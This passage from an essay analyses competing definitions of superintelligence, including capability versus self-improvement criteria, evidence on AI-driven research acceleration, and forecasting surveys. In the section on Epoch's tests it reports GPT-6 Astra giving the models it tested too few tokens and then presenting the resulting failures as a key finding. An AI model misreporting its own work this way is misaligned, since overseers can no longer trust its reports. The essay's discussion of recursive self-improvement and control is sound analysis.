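Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect machines to surpass people at many other activities the way they have at chess. They attribute the machine's advantage in chess to speed, which they consider irrelevant to most work. In many fields, they think, the remaining mistakes are mostly "irreducible error", which comes from randomness in the world and can't be removed by any intelligence. They predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple tools, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

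Forecasting shows what such a ceiling would look like. One common score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If an event's true probability is *p* and the forecaster says *f*, the expected score is

$$p(1-p) + (f-p)^2$$

The first term is the irreducible error. For events with a true probability of 70%, a perfect forecaster averages 0.21, and someone who always says 60% averages 0.22. If trained people are already that accurate, AI has almost no room to improve on them.

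But the "true probability" depends on what a forecaster can find out. Suppose better information would split those events into two equal groups, one with a 95% chance of happening and the other with 45%. Someone who could tell the groups apart would score about 0.15 on average, so 0.21 was not a limit set by the world. *AI is not normal technology* argues more generally that people with limited understanding can't judge how random the world is.

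The essay reports that, as of May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute had found language models ahead of the median public forecaster and about 20% behind "superforecasters", people with exceptional track records. The institute's latest trend line projected that the models would catch up with superforecasters by mid-2027. The essay treats this as evidence that Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is failing, but that is premature, because AI could also catch up if there were a ceiling near the best human performance. If AI levels off there, the ceiling is probably real. If it goes on to beat teams of superforecasters by a clear margin, people were further from the limit than Narayanan and Kapoor thought.

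On persuasion, the essay cites a 2025 experiment in which GPT-4, when it could tailor its arguments to the individual, was more persuasive than humans in most one-on-one debates. That result is superhuman, but the participants risked nothing by changing their minds. Narayanan and Kapoor had already raised this problem with an earlier test, in which people could lose at most a £20 bonus, which went to charity. Researchers can't ethically try to talk volunteers into seriously harming themselves, so the prediction may never be properly tested. Narayanan and Kapoor also say it is unclear how to treat human limits such as impatience. This matters because an AI no more eloquent than a good salesman could still have great influence if it never tired and could talk to millions of people at once.

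Mathematics is the clearest case of people performing far below what is possible. In November 2026, an Anthropic mathematician working with the company's model Claude released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a statement from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. Bauschard lists it among several AI results from a single week. The validity of a proof doesn't depend on chance, so irreducible error can't explain why mathematicians had gone 167 years without finding one. Either speed explains AI's success, in which case it matters in much more intellectual work than Narayanan and Kapoor supposed, or AI has some other advantage.

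The proof doesn't contradict their claim about people acting with AI, since a mathematician took part in it. They also allowed that AI would pull far ahead in a few fields, and they never said mathematics wouldn't be one of them. But the result makes their general expectation less likely to be right, because mathematics has little in common with chess except clear rules and a definite way to tell whether an answer is right. AI may advance more slowly in fields that lack those features.

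Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) have since said, in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, that they underplayed jagged capability and so underestimated how quickly AI could improve in areas such as cybersecurity. They still consider their framework useful for understanding AI's effects on society.

In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote that July, Narayanan (2026) said the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement. He doubted that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. But his exception means that someone who uses the self-improvement criterion could accept everything he says about current AI and still reserve "superintelligence" for the development that might make his framework obsolete.

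### Does the word mislead people?

Amber Sinha, a contributing editor at Tech Policy Press, objects to the word's effect on the public and lawmakers. In September 2026, President Trump told the United Nations that whoever wins "super intelligence" wins. Days later, Sinha (2026) argued in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* that the vocabulary of AI distorts people's understanding, makes them worry about the wrong things and derails law and policy.

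Sinha traces the problem to 1955, when John McCarthy chose the phrase "artificial intelligence" for a funding proposal, largely to distinguish the project from the rival field of cybernetics. Marvin Minsky, who signed the same proposal, later called intelligence a "suitcase word" because people pack so many mental processes into it. Sinha also objects to "hallucination", the usual term for a language model's false statements, because it suggests a mind that normally perceives the truth and has had a lapse, whereas the model produces true and false statements in the same way. In Sinha's view, both the panic over rogue machine minds and the utopian hype about AI depend on such metaphors.

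"AGI" is a recent example of how much a term can change. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, an article for Scientific American that same month, George Musser describes how business leaders took the term over from a small community of researchers who had used it during the 1990s, when AI was out of favour. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google vice president, told Musser that many people now use "AGI" to mean superintelligence, or to ask whether a machine is conscious or has a soul. Yet generality is separate from level of ability, since a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate.

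Some critics also see self-interest behind the talk of superintelligence. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, accuses technology's "prophets" of presenting a godlike AI as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can protect humanity from it. Such a motive is a good reason to check their claims carefully, but it doesn't show that the claims are false.

With Musser's distinction, lawmakers could use the terms more carefully by stating separately how many tasks a system must be able to do and how well. Sinha's article can also be used to defend the word. It describes AI as a "family resemblance" concept, Wittgenstein's name for a group of things that share overlapping features but no single essence, and notes that the legal scholar Daniel Solove treats privacy the same way. Legislators protect privacy without having found its essence, so they could also regulate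 superintelligence if they specified which systems each rule covered.

Sinha's argument may also be too broad. It applies to "artificial intelligence", "neural network" and "learning" as well, and a regulator who gave up all those terms would have trouble saying what the rules covered. Researchers could test whether "superintelligence" is worse than the others by describing the same product to two groups, using the word with only one of them, and comparing what each group expects the product to do. The objection is strongest against the US government's new usage, because a voter who reads that an agency has bought superintelligence can't tell whether the software can do the work of a world-class scientist or only filter spam.

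### Does the word assume an explosion?

People who know the word "superintelligence" from Good or Bostrom often take an intelligence explosion to be part of its meaning. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), by the philosopher David Thorstad, argues that the case for such an explosion is weak. Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that machines can have general intelligence and come close to the human level, but he doubts that their intelligence would then grow at an accelerating rate through many rounds of self-improvement.

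Thorstad stresses that this is a strong assumption. At a steady 2% a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold, so most advocates assume hyperbolic growth, which reaches infinity in a finite time. In Bostrom's model, intelligence first doubles after 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. World population once seemed to be on a similar curve, and a model published in 1960 predicted that it would become infinite by 2026. Growth slowed instead, and the projection Thorstad cites levels off at about 11 billion people.

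He gives several reasons to expect that AI's growth will also slow. A single bottleneck can hold up the whole process, and physical limits eventually stop most kinds of rapid growth. Good ideas also get harder to find. After adjusting for inflation, drug companies won approval for more than forty drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s, but less than one in the 2000s. Exponential increases in computing power have brought roughly linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction.

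Thorstad finds the opposing arguments weak. The philosopher David Chalmers proposed that more intelligent designers always build proportionately more intelligent systems. As evidence, he argued that Alan Turing was only a fairly small amount better at design than an average person, yet Turing could design a computer while the average person could design nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single observation from the start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it can't show that the same relationship would hold through many later rounds of design.

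Still, diminishing returns don't rule out acceleration, because in a closed loop the number of AI researchers also grows. In the growth model, good ideas get harder to find whether *r*, the returns to research, is 2 or 0.7, but progress speeds up in the first case and slows down in the second. Thorstad is right only in the second case, and current estimates of *r* are too uncertain to show which case is closer to reality.

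Thorstad's evidence from games depends on the choice of units. Chess ratings use the Elo scale, on which each 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds by ten. A program that gains 400 points every decade improves linearly in rating but exponentially in odds. Neither unit is obviously the right one for intelligence, so chess can't show whether intelligence grows slowly or explosively. Thorstad is still right to ask advocates of an intelligence explosion what they think will grow.

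Even if Thorstad is right about growth, a system could still surpass people across nearly every domain after decades of steady progress. The explosion he criticises is supposed to go much further. Chalmers, for example, imagined a machine at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. Thorstad's argument is therefore a good reason to define superintelligence without the explosion, as Good did, but not to abandon the word.

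### What to say instead

"Normal technology" has the wrong connotations for many readers. Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird* (2025) objects that AI is far more unknowable than electricity or the internet. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, questions how "normal" can describe a future Narayanan considers foreseeable, in which chief executives could leave most of their big decisions to AI. A legal reviewer for Jotwell expects the phrase to cause "constructive misinterpretation". The writer Audrey Watters rejected it in a talk on AI in education, *Refusing "Normal Technology"* (2026). Narayanan himself says people hear "normal" and assume they know what it means. They can easily miss that he compares AI with the industrial revolution.

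"Co-superintelligence" keeps the word but applies it to people and AI together. In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, Weston and Foerster (2025) of Meta's research laboratory argue that AI should learn to do research with people instead of improving itself alone. Narayanan ended his keynote with the same term, although he had argued a year earlier that "superintelligence" clouds people's thinking. The term works as a research goal, but it doesn't describe a machine that no longer needs people.

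"Transformative AI" usually means AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. The term focuses on consequences, which are what most people care about. But consequences depend on prices, laws and customs as well as the technology, so a mediocre system that every business used might qualify even though a superhuman one that stayed in a laboratory wouldn't. Narayanan could also accept that AI will be transformative in this sense, so the term doesn't distinguish his view from that of people who expect superintelligence.

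Anthropic prefers the term "powerful AI", which sounds less like science fiction. But Amodei defines it mainly by what a system can do, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor use "power" for the ability to change the world. Adopting the term therefore loses the distinction between capability and power, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider the most important one.

For most laws and safety rules, it would be better to name the capability. A rule could cover any system that can break into well-defended computers without human help, and examiners could test for that without deciding whether the system was intelligent. Kapoor and Narayanan similarly favour separate defences against specific dangers such as cyberattacks, biological threats and military AI. But a list of capabilities covers only the dangers its writers have thought of, and they can misjudge even those, as Kapoor and Narayanan did with the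 pace of progress in cybersecurity. It could also miss a system that stayed just below every threshold but was dangerous when it combined its abilities.

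## Whether a system can pass one test and fail the other

The capability criterion and the self-improvement criterion would apply to the same machines if every machine with one property also had the other. Describing a coherent system that has only one of the properties is enough to show that the criteria differ in principle. Whether they differ in practice depends on what AI companies have built and could build.

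### Four combinations

| | Improves itself without people | Does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Surpasses humans broadly** | The autonomous laboratory | The frozen expert |
| **Does not** | The self-improving specialist | The office assistant |

The autonomous laboratory is an AI that outperforms the best people in nearly every field and also runs its own development. Every two months it designs, trains and tests a successor, then hands over its work. It is a superintelligence by both criteria. The office assistant meets neither, because it drafts letters only about as well as a competent clerk and its engineers produce the better version released each spring.

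The frozen expert is a hypothetical system that writes better briefs than any barrister, diagnoses better than any physician and plans better experiments than any physicist. The company that trained it has fixed its parameters, erases its memory after every conversation and gives it no access to training code. Good and Bostrom would both have called this system superintelligent, although it will not improve over time.

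AI research is probably one of the fields in which the frozen expert outperforms people, so it could design a better successor if its owners asked for one. It therefore fails the self-improvement test only if the test concerns what a system does, rather than what it could do if allowed. The question does not arise under OpenAI's "Critical" threshold, because evidence of either kind is enough to meet it.

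A system could meet the pure self-improvement criterion while doing only machine-learning research. It would rewrite training code, run experiments and train its own replacement, which would find the next improvement a little sooner. But it couldn't draft a contract or run a school, so Morris and colleagues would class it as narrow AI, like a chess program.

Suppose the specialist trains a general model that surpasses people at everything. The specialist still can't draft a contract, but the model it trained can. A definition therefore has to specify whether it applies to a single model or to a series of models, each built by the one before.

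### Mathematics and office work in late 2026

The strongest case that AI has surpassed humans is in mathematics. In September 2026 OpenAI published a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can "blow up", meaning that a smooth outside force can drive a smooth flow to infinite speed. The origin of the method is disputed.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came two months after the earlier proof, which makes a fluke less likely. AI also does very well on mathematics tests. According to the newsletter Latent Space, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest versions of FrontierMath, a benchmark of advanced mathematics problems.

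Results on ordinary office work have been very different. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress and employs Hong. No model met the group's standard for its own staff on any task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores.

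An October edition of the tests used 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that each model received its own workspace and Google account, and about as much context as a new employee would. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

The percentages are shares of the items on a marking scheme that Epoch would also apply to an employee's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains that a score of 65% still counts as a failure, because a manager would reject the work or send it back. The items a system misses also tend to be the hard ones. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. GPT-6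 Astra then reported these failures as a key finding about the models.

The result "none of six models on any task" makes the models look weaker than they are. Epoch had removed a basic chart-making task from the tests because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try. If testers keep removing the tasks that AI has mastered, AI will always fail most of those that remain. A human recruit would also get comments on a first draft. In the November tests, two Claude models analysed a data centre at the level Epoch expects of a contractor.

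Even so, the standard was a competent employee at a small research organisation, which is far below the best human, let alone a field of 20,000 experts. A system that falls short of that standard in graphic design, research reports and experiment design does not surpass humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

These cases help explain jagged capability. AI systems, like self-improvement loops, do best where a computer can check the result, such as a mathematical proof. Nobody has a program that can check whether a chart is clear or an experiment is worth running. Hong and colleagues found that models did better on well-defined tasks such as coding, and worse on tasks that required judgement or picking up a style from examples. Fable 5.1 was given many examples of Epoch's graphics and still produced a cluttered one.

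The number of attempts may explain part of the contrast, since Epoch's October tests allowed only one per task. But extra attempts help much less when nobody can easily tell which is best. Models in the November study ranked their own output above better human work, so letting them choose among many drafts might not have helped.

Capability is also uneven within fields. Mantell and Stewart report that GPT-6 Astra won 98% of its runs at the basic level of the strategy video game Slay the Spire but 17% at the hardest, where top human players win an estimated 85%. The differences between models can be smaller. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Astra a record 170 on Epoch's mathematics index but 164 on software engineering, three points behind Fable 5.1.

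Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, which he defines as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer. He finds that the model's remaining gaps are harder to describe because they are no longer simple errors or invented facts. Even his definition of AGI falls far short of superintelligence, because it requires only parity with experts and excludes physical work and dealing with people.

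### How much AI research AI does

The largest figures for AI's role in its own development are for writing code. HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor* reports that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer there added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that one engineer had not written any code by hand for five months.

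Producing eight times as much code can speed up research by much less than a factor of eight. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time writing code, and AI makes that half eight times as fast. The whole job then takes 0.5 + 0.0625 = 0.5625 of the original time, so research is about 1.8 times as fast. The real gain could be smaller, because people who can get code with almost no effort will ask for some they would never have bothered to write.

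Tests of research skill are more informative. BeInCrypto's *Anthropic Admits AI Is Learning to Build Better AI Faster Than Expected* describes one in which Anthropic gives each new model a program that trains a small AI and asks the model to make the program run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it three times as fast on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Like a mathematical proof, the task has a clear measure of success.

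In a second test, of judgement, Anthropic showed models the record of a research session up to the point where a human researcher was about to take a wrong turn. Mythos Preview chose a better next step 64% of the time, compared with 51% for Claude Opus 4.5 five months earlier. The test used only moments at which the researchers had gone wrong, so the 64% doesn't measure how often the model's judgement is better than theirs in general. A fair comparison would also include the moments at which they were right.

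The best evidence about speed comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's performance data, computing power, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the main result as Anthropic improving its models at roughly twice its previous pace on well-defined tasks. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

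Estimates vary widely around "twice". Lorica gives estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how the analysts treat the benchmarks, and 1.4 times when they include models from other companies. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives a range of about 1.3 to 3 times and explains that the baseline is the rate of progress between March 2024 and October 2025. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

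The 80% figure has also met a specific objection. METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models doesn't explain the acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points to the computing power used for experiments instead. Researchers who have more ideas need more chips to test them, so a company whose researchers become more productive will probably buy more. Tadepalli represents this with a formula in which *L* is the amount of research labour, human or AI, and *K* is the computing power for experiments:

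$$\text{rate of progress} \propto L^{0.55} \times K^{0.45}$$

If AI doubles the effective labour and computing power for experiments stays the same, progress speeds up by a factor of 2^0.55, or about 1.46. Doubling the pace through labour alone would take about 3.5 times as much labour. If computing power also doubles, twice the labour is enough. Tadepalli allows for growth in computing power and puts AI's share of the acceleration below 50%.

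Even the 80% figure would not mean that AI does 80% of the research. If progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, removing the AI would cut the pace from 2 times the old rate to about 1.2 times. The self-improvement criterion depends on what would happen if the human researchers left instead, which nobody has measured.

A company could therefore cross a threshold for speed while people still directed the work, and Anthropic may already have done so. Its July 2026 policy sets a threshold called "dramatic acceleration", which requires progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much. The increase must plausibly come from AI automating research, not from extra computing power. Anthropic had told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works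 at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks its findings show that the company already has. That conclusion is less secure if Tadepalli is right about the chips.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) also separates code output from progress, tracking lines of code changed, experiments run and a capability index under different headings, along with how researchers divide their time. According to Latent Space, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called GPT-6 Astra the automated AI research intern he wanted. An intern does real research, but someone else chooses the project and judges the result.

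A more direct way to test for autonomy would be to list everything AI researchers do and rate how much of each task AI has taken over. Epoch AI's _Toward an O*NET for AI R&D_ (2026) makes a first attempt, rating more than sixty tasks from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where it works from start to finish with little or no human involvement. At level 4, AI completes most of a task from a general request, but a person supervises and approves the output. The ratings are subjective, and some tasks may not need automating. For example, AI systems doing research might not need to write each other memos.

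Anthropic defines full recursive self-improvement as AI that autonomously designs and develops its own successor. HotHardware reports that, in the company's view, this has not happened and isn't inevitable. AI in late 2026 therefore fails both tests, although it has achieved superhuman results in one field and has a large effect on the speed of its own development.

### A definition that demands both

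*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* joins the two criteria in one definition. It takes its name from the astronomer Nikolai Kardashev's ranking of civilisations by the energy they use, and runs from fixed automation at level 0 to full AGI at level 4 and superintelligence at level 5. A system has to pass six "gates" to reach level 5:

| Gate | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Superhuman margin | A statistically clear lead over expert teams in at least 95% of families of tasks |
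| Curvature | Self-improvement that does not slow down in at least 80% of families, and slows only a little in the rest |
| Coordination, physical action and world knowledge | At least 0.9 out of 1 on each; software may skip physical action if it meets stricter standards on the other two |
| Economic dominance | At least 0.9 on work done per dollar |
| Innovation | At least 0.8 on a measure of how often the system adds useful tools or successfully revises itself |
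| Leap | An overall score two fixed steps above level 4 |

The paper is inconsistent about what the margin gate requires. The formula requires a clear lead in every family of tasks, which would make coverage 100%, and the paper says it keeps the 95% figure "as a reminder". But its later proof treats 95% as enough. With 100 families, a system that has a clear lead over people in 95 and loses to them in five would fail the gate under the formula but pass it under the proof.

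The curvature gate is meant to detect self-reinforcing improvement. It measures how much the system's overall score rises for each unit of resources it uses. If that gain grows as the system uses more resources, curvature is positive. Because scores can't exceed 1, gains must shrink near the top, so the paper stretches the scale with one of two formulas before measuring curvature. One counts how many times the system has halved its shortfall from a perfect score, and the other counts how many times it has doubled its odds (the score divided by the shortfall).

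The choice of formula can decide the result. Suppose a system halves its shortfall with each unit of resources:

| Resources spent | Score | Halvings of the shortfall from 1 | Doublings of the odds from 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 2 | 1.58 |
| 2 | 0.875 | 3 | 2.81 |
| 3 | 0.9375 | 4 | 3.91 |

The third and last columns describe the same system. In the third, it gains exactly 1 each time, so its curvature is zero and it passes. In the last, its gains fall from 1.58 to 1.22 to 1.10, so its curvature is negative and it fails unless the examiners overlook the slowdown.

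A system that isn't improving can also pass the gate, which requires only that curvature not be negative. A frozen expert's score never changes, so its rate of improvement and its curvature are both zero. The innovation gate would exclude it, because a frozen system adds no tools and makes no revisions.

The scale also gives partial credit to revisions that involve people. It divides each revision into proposing, carrying out and checking the change, and by default each step counts for a third of the autonomy score. If engineers propose a change and the AI does the rest, the revision counts as two-thirds autonomous. The pure self-improvement criterion would not count it at all, because the engineers chose what to improve.

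People agree on how to classify the autonomous laboratory but disagree about the frozen expert and the self-improving specialist. A definition that requires a system to pass both tests puts these two below superintelligence, along with the office assistant. Yet a hospital would find the frozen expert very valuable, and someone worried about losing control of AI development would want to know about the specialist immediately. Wu's two-part definition for Alibaba has the same drawback.

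A joint definition hides the dispute more than it resolves it, but the scale partly makes up for this by reporting the component scores, which are more useful than the final label. Readers who care only about capability can look at the margin, and those who care about self-improvement can look at the revisions.

### Does either property bring the other?

A definition that combines the two properties would do little harm if systems acquired both at the same time. Good expected that a machine better than people at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, and its owners would have strong commercial reasons to use it for that.

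The inference can fail if AI research is among the exceptions that "virtually all" allows. The benchmark *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) includes recursive self-improvement as one of eleven domains, alongside law and chip design. On a similar benchmark with twenty equally weighted domains, a system could fail completely at AI research and still pass 95% of the domains. A definition based on averages permits this exception, though it seems unlikely to last because AI companies care more about AI research than about most other skills.

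The frozen expert's owners could also keep its capability from leading to self-improvement by withholding the training code, chips and permission it needs. Or the expert might already be close to the limit of what software can do, with nothing substantial left to improve. Diminishing returns alone would not make it fail the self-improvement criterion, which has no minimum speed. A machine that improved itself by 1% a year without human help would still meet it.

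The opposite argument is that self-improvement brings capability. A system that can do all of AI research can choose what kind of AI to build, and it could build one good at everything. Ord makes the related point that models in which AI only becomes more efficient give something of a lower bound, because at every stage the AI could also do research that makes it more intelligent.

This argument can fail in more ways. If the returns to research are below 1, progress slows down, as in the growth model, and the system may take decades to reach a superhuman level. Progress may also level off. Ord notes that exponential growth is often the start of an S-shaped curve, because some limiting effect, such as overcrowding in a population, is tiny at first and dominates later. The two curves look almost the same early on, so nobody could tell from a few years of rapid self-improvement whether progress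 would level off above or below human level in other fields.

The gains might also be limited to tasks where success is easy to measure. A specialist system that judged its successors by their scores in mathematics and programming could make progress every month without producing one that could design a clear chart. METR's evidence doesn't rule this out, because it comes largely from tasks with clear answers.

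*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* offers a formal proof that self-improvement leads to superintelligence if several conditions hold. The proof starts with a level 3 system, or "baby AGI", which improves itself in several fields but remains well short of human professionals in many, and concludes that it will reach level 5 after using a finite amount of resources. One condition is that, in every family of tasks, the system's margin over experts grows by at least some fixed amount per unit of resources until it is large enough to pass.

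That condition assumes most of what the theorem is supposed to prove. If a system's margin starts at 0.5, the pass mark is 2 and the margin rises by at least 0.1 per unit, the system will pass within 15 units. The arithmetic is correct, but someone who doubts that self-improvement leads to broad superiority is doubting that the margin will keep rising in every field.

Another condition can't hold indefinitely, because it implies that the system's gain in overall score per unit of resources never falls, yet the score can't exceed 1. A system that starts at 0.6 and gains at least 0.01 per unit would reach that limit within 40 units. The condition needs to hold only until the system reaches level 5, but the theorem gives no reason to think that a real system would reach that level before the condition failed.

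Some of the failures in Epoch's study were failures at research, so they bear on both arguments. An AI that mistakes a fault in its own setup for a discovery, or prefers its own work to something better, can't yet be trusted to decide which version of itself to keep. A self-improving specialist would need to overcome these weaknesses, and the judgement it acquired would probably help it with other kinds of work too. This makes a specialist that stays narrow less plausible than it appears in the four-way table. The frozen expert doesn't face this difficulty, because once a broadly superhuman system exists, its owners only have to decide not to let it work on its successor, and keep to that decision.

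## How the choice of definition moves the forecast date

A machine could meet one criterion for superintelligence years before another, so a predicted date means little unless the forecaster says which one it refers to. Small differences in wording can also change the forecast. A 2023 survey of AI researchers produced dates 69 years apart for two nearly identical events.

### Every task or every occupation

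*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues in the previous year. Of these, 1,714 forecast when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive, meaning that unaided machines "can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Another 774 forecast when "full automation of labor" would arrive, meaning that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. Both definitions concern what is feasible, whether or not employers adopt it.

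Each respondent gave three pairs of years and probabilities. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and then averaged the curves. The average reached 50% in 2047 for high-level machine intelligence and in 2116 for full automation. Neither date is the median respondent's answer. The average reached 10% in 2027 and 2037 respectively, so the two groups were much closer on the earliest plausible date.

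The gap is odd because occupations consist of tasks. A machine that could do every task could do every job, so full automation should come no later than high-level machine intelligence. But the 2016 and 2022 surveys also found gaps of more than sixty years. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that 352 researchers in the 2016 survey gave full automation an even chance of arriving within 122 years.

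Grace and colleagues don't know the cause, but they suggest several. Only the question about machine intelligence included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about full automation came after others about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and after a request to name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about real jobs may have brought obstacles to mind. People may also have included physical work when they thought about occupations but not when they thought about tasks. The jobs people named are some evidence against this last explanation, since the largest group, with 91 answers, was computing and mathematics.

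The form of the question can change the forecast date even when the definition stays the same. Half the respondents gave the years in which the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half gave the chance for fixed dates, such as 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. For high-level machine intelligence, the chance reached 50% after 17 years in the first format and 34 in the second. Grace and colleagues weighted the formats equally, so their 2047 forecast combines dates of roughly 2040 and 2057.

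The survey treated superintelligence as a later step, so none of these dates is a forecast of it. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans within two years of high-level machine intelligence, and a 60% chance within thirty. Quoting 2047 as the researchers' date for superintelligence is therefore a mistake, because it is their date for high-level machine intelligence, which most of them expected to come much earlier.

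### A more exact question

Newer surveys define their milestones in more detail. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly questions AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In spring 2026 it asked them about AGI, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. To count as AGI, a commercially available system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The baseline is professionals' performance in 2025. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as the human labour it replaces.

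The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI in this sense would exist before 2100 and, if so, expected it in 2050. Superforecasters gave the same probability and a median of 2047. It is easy to shorten this to "experts expect AGI by 2050", but that drops the condition. Half of 80% is only 40%, so the experts' overall chance for 2050 is about 40%. They gave 2065 as the date with a 75% chance, again assuming that AGI arrives this century. Drawing a straight line between the two dates puts the overall even-odds point in the late 2050s. (This is approximate, because the medians may come from different people.)

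A footnote in the same article defines AGI more strictly, as a system that outperforms the top human on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, rather than one that beats the 90th percentile. The forecast also depends on more than half the panel agreeing that AGI exists, so a panellist has to predict both what AI will be able to do and how colleagues will apply the definition.

An earlier LEAP question described slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030 and asked what percentage of the panel would choose each as the best match. Suppose everyone is certain that 2030 will fall halfway between the slow and moderate descriptions, and that the panel will split evenly. Each person would answer 50% for slow and 50% for moderate, and a reader may mistake these figures for probabilities even though nobody doubts what will happen. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's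 *Introducing LEAP*, the institute revised its report after critics identified an error involving this kind of framing.

The post *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's …* (2025) argues that even the slow scenario described something close to AGI. Panellists who thought AGI was decades away had no scenario that matched their view, so their choice of "slow" was weak evidence of what they expected.

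### Forecasts in late 2026

Public statements by AI leaders usually come with much less explanation. *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* (程, 2026), a round-up for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, reports that Greg Brockman of OpenAI declared on 3 September 2026 that humanity had entered the AGI era. Three days later Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said AGI was here "now", but added that AI agents had no chance of building a trillion-dollar Nvidia on their own. Huang evidently uses "AGI" for something that falls well short of running a large company.

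In October, Demis Hassabis said AGI was still two to three years away. By AGI he means human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities, according to Kanchwala's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. Hassabis has also proposed an "Einstein test", in which an AI that knows only the science from before Einstein's discoveries must make those discoveries itself. He and Brockman could agree about what GPT-6 Astra can do and still disagree about whether AGI has arrived.

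His Google DeepMind co-founder, Shane Legg, uses a lower threshold, "Minimal AGI", which he defines as an AI that can do the kinds of cognitive task that people typically can. In November 2026, Digg reported that Legg put the chance of reaching it before 2028 at over 50%, and provisionally at 65%.

The AI Futures Project defines its milestones more precisely. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), all of its forecasters expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. This milestone is the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on automated researchers than employ the world's best human team without AI. They separately forecast AI that is better than top experts at virtually all tasks, the stage before ASI.

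Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, sets the rules of each question in advance. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, which copies a Metaculus question, requires a single unified system that meets several criteria, including passing a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio in which judges try to expose the machine. Metaculus also has a question about "weakly general" AI and another about how long superintelligence will take to follow weakly general AI.

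| Forecaster and date | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Greg Brockman, September 2026 | The "AGI era" | Already begun |
| Elon Musk, 2026 | AI surpasses the smartest humans | 2026 or 2027 |
| Dario Amodei, reported October 2026 | A turning point for AGI | 2026 to 2027 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Probably 2027 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
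| Shane Legg, November 2026 | "Minimal AGI" | 65% before 2028 |
| Metaculus, mid-2026 | Weakly general AI | Median September 2027 |
| Sam Altman, October 2025 | A "legitimate AI researcher" at OpenAI | By 2028 |
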